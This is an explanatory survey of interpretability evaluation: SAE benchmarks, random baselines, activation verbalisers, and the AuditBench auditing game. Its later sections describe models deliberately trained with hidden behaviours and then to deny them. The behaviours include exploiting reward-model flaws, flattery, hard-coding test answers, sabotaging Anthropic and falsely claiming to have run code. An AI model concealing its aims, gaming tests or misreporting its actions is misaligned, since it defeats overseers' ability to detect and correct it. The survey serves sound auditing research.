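- RAVEL edits features to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.
- Automated interpretation scores written explanations of the features.

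### Scoring an explanation

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) scored explanations by how well they predict where a feature is active. They sampled 200 features from each SAE and, for each one, showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts in which the feature was most active. The model wrote a short description of the feature. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini received the description and 100 other texts, 50 in which the feature was active and 50 random ones in which it was not, and predicted which texts activated the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

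A vague description can do well on this test. Suppose a feature is active only when a text mentions a Polish city, and it has two candidate descriptions, "Polish cities" and "places". The predictor using "Polish cities" misses two small towns, while the one using "places" accepts every text that mentions any place, including 5 of the 50 random texts.

| Description | Active texts accepted | Inactive texts rejected | Score |
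|---|---|---|---|
| "Polish cities", random inactive texts | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.98 |
| "Places", random inactive texts | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0.95 |
| "Polish cities", inactive texts about other cities | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.98 |
| "Places", inactive texts about other cities | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.50 |

Random texts are seldom close to the feature's real boundary, so a description that is far too broad loses little score on them. The even split between active and inactive texts hides the problem further. If the feature is active in one text in 1,000 and a tenth of all other texts mention a place, only about 1% of the texts that match the description "places" will activate the feature.

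Actual descriptions can be vaguer than this. In one example from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), a feature's top examples all contained the word fragment "lat", but the explanation was "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", followed by a list of almost everything a noun can refer to.

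The predictor is also a judge, so its errors need checking, just as those of relevance judges do in search. But even a perfect judge would show only that the description predicts when the feature is active, and the model may still not use the feature.

### Data built from known features

Researchers can test whether any of these scores track the right features by generating artificial activity from directions they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues made vectors of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 random directions from a list of 3,200. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity. The SAEs differed mainly in how they limit the number of active features. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch.

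| True features | SAE | Explained variance | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | TopK | – | 99.9% |
| All equally common | BatchTopK | 0.67 | 0.1% |
| A few common, many rare | TopK | 0.71 | 43% |
| A few common, many rare | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 0.71 | 7% to 9% |

In the last two rows, the explained variance is the same, although one SAE found about five times as many true features as the others. Almost all the true features the SAEs found were common ones. This is expected, because the rarest features occur about once in 300,000 samples and contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction error.

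Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, but their data are probably harder than real activity in one respect. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical direction has a cosine of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour, so features are easy to confuse.

The corresponding figure is 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. Some of the benchmark's features form hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and others tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, so they can recover at most a quarter of the benchmark's features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the SAEs too small on purpose, because SAEs for language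 models are probably always too small as well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it matches best, and calculate its F1 score. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, averaging about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for classifiers trained directly on the true labels, but they were relatively poor at reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their active features one after another, had the best reconstruction, so someone choosing an SAE by explained variance would have picked them even though their features matched the true ones badly. Increasing the overlap between the true features improved Matching Pursuit's reconstruction but made its features worse.

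Chanin used the same data to check SAEBench's tests on 35 SAEs of five types. Each SAE direction is paired with a different true direction, and the SAE's true quality is the average cosine across these pairs. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between that quality and the SAEs' scores on a synthetic version of each test. The middle column shows how far apart two scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise, based on repeating the real tests five times on a single SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

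| SAEBench measure | Score on the Gemma SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.086 | -0.64 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 | not testable |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 | not testable |

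With 500 features removed, better SAEs got worse SCR scores. Even with ten removed, the usual setting, a perfect SAE made of 4,096 true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is probably because a perfect SAE has only one feature for the unwanted property, so the test also removes nine features that it should leave alone. TPP's correlation was 0.60, but it was 0.71 for true features that the SAEs had no room to represent, so TPP must be measuring something other than how well the SAEs represent the features.

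Sparse probing did best, but its scores saturate. With 16 features, nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy at detecting single true features, even though their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The measures are also too coarse for the comparisons researchers usually want to make. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs.

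The usefulness of a planted list depends on the assumptions behind it. Both sets of synthetic data assume that every feature is a straight direction, which may be false for some concepts, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they are related. Varying the synthetic model changed SCR's correlation with true quality from as high as 0.90 to as low as -0.10. Automated interpretation cannot be tested this way, because a random direction has no meaning to describe.

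### Autoencoders on random networks

Another approach is to run the whole procedure on an untrained network. Heap and colleagues took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their parameters with random numbers of similar size. They trained SAEs on both the original and randomized models and scored 100 features from each SAE. In their version of the test, a language model reads a description of a feature and texts with certain words marked, then judges whether the feature is active on the marked words. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one.

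The curves for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, but they were further apart in smaller models. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. Heap and colleagues also included a control in which every occurrence of a word starts from a new random vector. The control's explanation scores stayed close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the test does not give everything a high score.

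The control suggests what a random network inherits from the text. In an ordinary transformer, trained or not, a given word always starts as the same vector. Random layers transform that vector but do not erase the difference between words. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, $x=Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active items and the columns of $D$ are their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

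$$Wx=(WD)z.$$

The output combines the same few items, but with new directions. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "papers" or "Stark" in a random network, and an explanation that says the first feature represents the word "papers" will be correct. Small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may even make activity sparser, but the experiments don't establish how much each effect contributes.

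To separate such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t,$$

which is 0 bits for a feature active only on "papers" and 3 bits for one equally active on eight tokens. It rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. High entropy is no sign of quality by itself, because the control had the highest of all. Only the trained model had many features that were both spread over several tokens and easy to explain, such as one for economic development and business. A benchmark could score those features separately, so that single words do not raise the average.

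Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs have learned something from trained models, though they do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from them. They also discuss two earlier studies with different results. In one, explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In the other, SAEs found much more structure in trained models of chess than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that words are.

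### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues leave the language model intact and make part of the SAE random instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains each feature's direction. One baseline keeps the encoder at its random starting values and trains the decoder, and a second keeps the decoder fixed and trains the encoder. In a third, the decoder directions can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs.

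| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The SAE with nearly random directions had an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current measures cannot show that features are meaningful.

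"Match" is too strong, because no single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. Below the first row of the table, the SAE that scores best on probing is not the one that scores best on RAVEL. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing, so the SAE with a random encoder keeps about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and the one with random directions almost 90%. Across both language models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

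The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any concept at right angles to that point. Among this SAE's 73,728 random directions, the closest to a given concept would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the restricted directions have practically no chance of closely matching a given concept, but a partial match of 0.6 may be enough for probing and editing. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the RAVEL score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, though even that limit allows a cosine of 0.31 with such a concept.

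Explanation scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. This baseline trains its encoder freely, so its score of 0.88 is unsurprising. The random encoder is the fair test, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Explanation scores therefore do fall when the part of the SAE they measure is random, though some random features still score well.

Some of the other results reflect how the measures work. RAVEL averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing can get about half the maximum score. On a layer of Llama 3 8B, one baseline failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing. It still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. A near tie on that layer is therefore little evidence of whether the features are meaningful.

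The baselines are most useful as a reference point. For example, a new type of SAE that scores 0.73 on RAVEL barely beats nearly random directions, which reach 0.728. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines beside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each measure. They present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

### Tools that put activity into words

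In a newer kind of tool, a second language model, the verbaliser, receives the first model's internal activity and answers questions about it in plain language, without using a list of features. The activity contains a good deal of the input text, so the verbaliser might work out what the text was and then answer from its own knowledge. If so, we would learn nothing about the first model from its answers that we couldn't learn by reading the text.

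*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a baseline that is given only the input text and the question. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as the currency of a country named in the text. LIT is a specially trained verbaliser that reads the activity at every token, while Patchscopes has no such training and reads the activity at one token.

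| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

In another test, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activity, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama, which also averaged 0.64.

The text-only model serves as a baseline, as BM25 does for training data attribution. When it does as well as the tool under test, passing the benchmark doesn't require the activity that the tool is supposed to read. As with BM25's lead in fact tracing, this doesn't prove that the tool finds nothing. The text-only baseline is also unusually strong here because it is a copy of the model under study, with the same factual knowledge.

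Invented facts can separate the two sources of knowledge, as in CATT. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies the verbaliser had never seen, which described imaginary people with imaginary countries and foods. Both tools scored zero on all six attributes. The researchers then taught a verbaliser about a larger set of such people and compared two cases.

| Who knows the invented facts | LIT, average | Patchscopes, average |
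|---|---|---|
| Both models | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Only the verbaliser | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The scores were about the same whether or not the model under study had learned the facts, so the verbaliser was probably using facts it had learned itself or guessing. With at most ten possible answers per attribute, guesses would often be right. The verbalisers may have failed partly because the activity contained little readable information about the facts, since a simple classifier trained on it averaged only 0.25.

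Later work has tried to design better tests. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a verbaliser on tasks such as predicting the surrounding text, but evaluates it on questions whose answers are absent from the input. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say such tools are still hard to evaluate, partly because they can reconstruct the text or give vague or made-up answers. The researchers released a broader set of tests, AObench, and found that their training changes made these tools only marginally more capable.

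The most direct reply comes from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which applied a verbaliser trained on one model, unchanged, to three fine-tuned copies of that model, each with a different secret word to conceal. The user's message and the surrounding template were identical for all three, yet the verbaliser gave three different answers. A system given only the text could not distinguish the copies, so the differences must come from the models' internal activity. A verbaliser could still pass this test and fill in other answers from its own knowledge, as in the experiments with imaginary people.

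## Models with planted hidden behaviours: AuditBench

Researchers gave each copy of a model its own secret word, so they knew what a verbaliser should find. An auditing game applies the same idea to unwanted behaviour. Developers train a model to behave badly in a specific way and to deny it. An investigator who does not know the behaviour examines the model and guesses what it is, and the organisers check the guess against what the developers planted. Many papers call a model trained this way a "model organism".

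### From human teams to agents

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four human teams investigate one model that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Three of the teams discovered this.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model in the same three stages. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, then trained it to act on the flaws, and finally to hide that it was doing so. The second stage left out five flaws, but the rebuilt model exploited those too, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Two unusual ways of prompting revealed the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original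 model but revealed almost nothing in the copy, although the hidden aim was the same.

Games with people are hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer cannot play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents. A single agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. However, the researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be too high. The game also involved only one model, so its results can't show which tools work in general.

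### AuditBench's models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

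Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of concealing it. The team trained transcript models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained document models on 40,000 invented documents describing an AI called PRISM-4 that behaves this way. During an audit, a system prompt identifies every model as PRISM-4.

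To teach concealment, the team collected conversations in which a model had confessed and rewrote the answers to remove the confession. They trained half of the models on the rewritten answers alone (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They also trained the other half away from the original confessions, using a method called KTO. When Sheshadri and colleagues released the first version, they reported that document models had confessed on about 51% of test prompts before concealment training, and transcript models on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

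All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did. The benchmark also has smaller versions based on Qwen 3 14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used preregistered criteria to select seven of these models that showed their behaviour clearly compared with the original Qwen. This filtering matters because an investigator has little chance of finding a behaviour that a model seldom shows, even if the answer key lists it.

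### How a guess counts as correct

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model it is investigating, and each test configuration adds one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares these with the description of the planted behaviour and marks the run as a success if at least one guess captures the core of that behaviour without being vague.

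This is Recall@10 with one correct answer, so nine wrong guesses do not lower the score. The benchmark does not measure false alarms on clean models either, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent is told this. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included clean models in a different auditing game. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not accuse two harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate of such an audit, and the saboteurs had not learned to hide.

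### Success with each tool

AuditBench's agent ran 16 times on each model, or 896 times per tool. Three of the tools change how the agent samples text from the model. Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue raw text, such as the start of a memo. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and the agent receives all the results. Petri is an automated auditor that holds its own test conversations, which the agent can read.

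| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering is one of five interpretability tools in the benchmark. It takes a direction that separates honest answers from deceptive ones and adds it to the model's internal activity. Another tool steers towards confession in the same way. The remaining three are lists of sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles (the verbalisers of the previous section), and the logit lens, which shows the words the model would predict if a middle layer were its last. The five tools averaged about 35%, the same as conversation alone. Excluding honesty steering raises the average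 to between 38% and 39%.

The effect of interpretability tools depended on the model's training. With SFT concealment, the tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document models and changed it by less than a percentage point on transcript models. With KTO, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points on document models and 3.8 on transcript models. Part of the advantage on SFT models may exist because the team chose the tools' settings using 12 of the 28 SFT models.

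The best tool depended just as much on how the model was trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document models with SFT and 82.6% of runs on those with KTO. Its overall rate of 58.0% therefore implies only about 31% on transcript models. Document models learned their behaviour from text about PRISM-4, and text completion prompts them to write more text like it, so the tool may be retrieving something close to the training data. On transcript models with KTO, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. A benchmark made only of document models would have clearly favoured scaffolded text completion, which would have been the wrong choice for auditing transcript models.

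### Finding evidence and using it

Running the agent hundreds of times is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without it. In one test, a language model saw all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output would point an investigator towards it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

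One cause is that the agent often doesn't use its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. With the plain version, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours in document models that the scaffolded version reliably brought out. Both versions sample from the model in the same way, so the difference comes from who writes the prompts and how many they write.

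Misleading output is another cause. Models steered towards honesty often made false admissions of misconduct, which the agent then followed up. Access to Petri's conversations also changed what the agent investigated. With them, the agent found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but the concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

The agent may also see good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model's planted behaviour is to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The model's active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. A judge who knows the answer would recognise that feature as a clue, so the static test is easier than a real investigation.

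When the agent did follow a clue, the gain could be large. One model was trained to express scepticism about specific laws on AI. In the document version with SFT, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with autoencoder features and in 14 with activation oracles. It found the behaviour in 15 runs with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, so even here interpretability had no advantage over prompting.

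AuditBench's main score measures the agent and the tool together. That is the right measure for someone who plans to run this agent, but a low score doesn't show that a tool's output lacks the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve. If so, the ranking of tools could change even if the tools stay the same.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The main objection to planted behaviours is that they may be too easy to read. Developers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model for a short time on data about almost nothing else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested 33 such models from four families, including some trained on risky financial advice like Rosser and Lee's. They ran each model and its original version on $N=10{,}000$ random web texts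 and averaged the difference in internal activity at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right]$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the activity of a middle layer at token $j$ of text $x$. The average difference revealed the planted behaviour even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "Culinary". Adding the difference to the model's activity made the model respond to a request for a joke with a baking manual.

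An agent that received these results and could send five prompts to both versions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but without these results did so for 39%. This standard was lenient, since naming the topic was often enough. When a detailed description was required, the first agent succeeded for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

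Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. The training texts all share a subject, so the model lowers its loss by representing that subject all the time. When they replaced the activity along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's activity, predictions of the training texts worsened, while predictions of ordinary web text improved in two of three models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

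AuditBench's results partly fit this objection. Its document models with SFT were the easiest to audit, averaging a 51.3% success rate across tools, compared with 22.2% for transcript models with KTO. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also finds that the planted changes are concentrated in the dominant direction of the difference between the old and new parameters. Some concentration was inevitable because the developers trained small adapters, which can change each parameter matrix in only a limited number of directions.

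But AuditBench's interpretability tools examine the planted model alone, without subtracting the original model's activity, so they cannot use the traces as Minder and colleagues did. The benchmark may therefore underrate interpretability for an auditor who has the original model. It may also overrate any tool that benefits from the narrow training data, and the success of text completion suggests that this includes prompting tools.

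### More natural ways to plant a behaviour

If narrow data causes the traces, mixing in unrelated text should remove them. In Minder and colleagues' tests, adding one unrelated text for every ten about the planted facts greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject. But the mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in a small Llama model.

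Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by adjusting the training until different versions of a model showed the behaviour about equally often. They planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. When the behaviours were equally strong, mixing in the same amount of unrelated data made activation oracles less accurate in two comparisons, more accurate in two and about as accurate in four. Some of the reduction that Minder and colleagues saw may therefore have come from weaker beliefs.

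Szablewski and colleagues also tried two more natural methods. In one, they altered part of the data for the model's original preference training, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else at that stage. In the other, they trained a different, clean model on the answers of a model with a planted quirk.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
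| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Altered data in the original preference training | 10.8% |
| From a teacher trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| From a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| From a teacher with preference training | 5.6% |

Learning from a teacher may help because the student trains on answers in the teacher's ordinary style and never sees the artificial texts. It also takes far less computation than repeating the original training.

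No training method was consistently the easiest or hardest to read. The ranking changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model, and for the submarine quirk even with the source of the training data. Retraining on the same data in a different order made little difference, so chance in training is an unlikely explanation, though the researchers checked this only for the baking facts. The models are also much smaller than AuditBench's, but a score from one way of planting a behaviour is still weak evidence about models built in another way.

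Artificial training can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car, and to answer only yes or no. When asked for an explanation, such a model might produce nothing. Wang, Bau and Wallace planted the same rules again with preference training, which restored much of the lost ability. The more a model's general knowledge and conversation improved, the more the logit lens tended to help an agent recover the rule. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

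These are correlations, and the first analysis found a clear link for only one of nine tools. But they show that a planted model can be unnatural in ways that push a tool's score in opposite directions. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend preference training, followed by averaging the planted model's parameters with the original's:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

A smaller $q$ keeps the model closer to normal but weakens the behaviour, so developers have to choose a compromise.

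Tools can also be tested on behaviours that nobody planted but that other researchers have documented. Kane and colleagues did this with a method that fine-tunes a small share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how readily the model adopts it. An earlier search through many prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. For this behaviour, training 5% of the adapter's parameters produced 64% of the effect of training them all. For two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, it produced none of the effect. The search may have missed some behaviours, so it is an incomplete reference for checking a tool's results, and the method only works on behaviours that researchers already suspect.

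### Real behaviours missing from the key

AuditBench's answer key lists one behaviour per model, but a model can have others. Llama 3.3 already had some before the developers changed it, and their training may have added more. If the agent reports one of these, the judge marks it wrong, just as a pooled search evaluation counts a relevant document as irrelevant if nobody has read it.

Sheshadri and colleagues found such a behaviour when they scanned 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations. In about a fifth of them, the model continued past the end of its answer and wrote an invented reply from the user. Nearly all of these transcripts came from KTO models. The cause was a bug in the training data, which put a user's message in place of the assistant's answer in an average of 11.2% of the training pairs. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated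 their experiments. In the worst model, the share of flagged answers fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives. An agent that reported the invented replies in the first version would have failed the audit even though its report was correct.

An unplanted finding takes up only one of ten guesses, so it does little harm unless the agent spends its effort there and misses the planted behaviour. The scan also flagged other oddities, but each appeared in less than 1% of repeated samples. Unplanted findings therefore probably did not distort the published success rates much. However, the scan could only cover what the agent had found. When the researchers later compared three retrained models directly with the original, they found more side effects, such as invented technical details about PRISM-4.

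The omission matters more for judging how useful a tool is, because a tool gets no credit for uncovering real but unplanted problems, which is the purpose of an actual audit. Anthropic's own agents found behaviours in Claude Opus 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. An organiser could also credit findings like these through repeated sampling, which Sheshadri and colleagues used to check the oddities in their scan. This would mean rerunning the prompts behind each unmatched guess on both the planted model and the original, and counting the guess as a separate success if the behaviour reliably returns.
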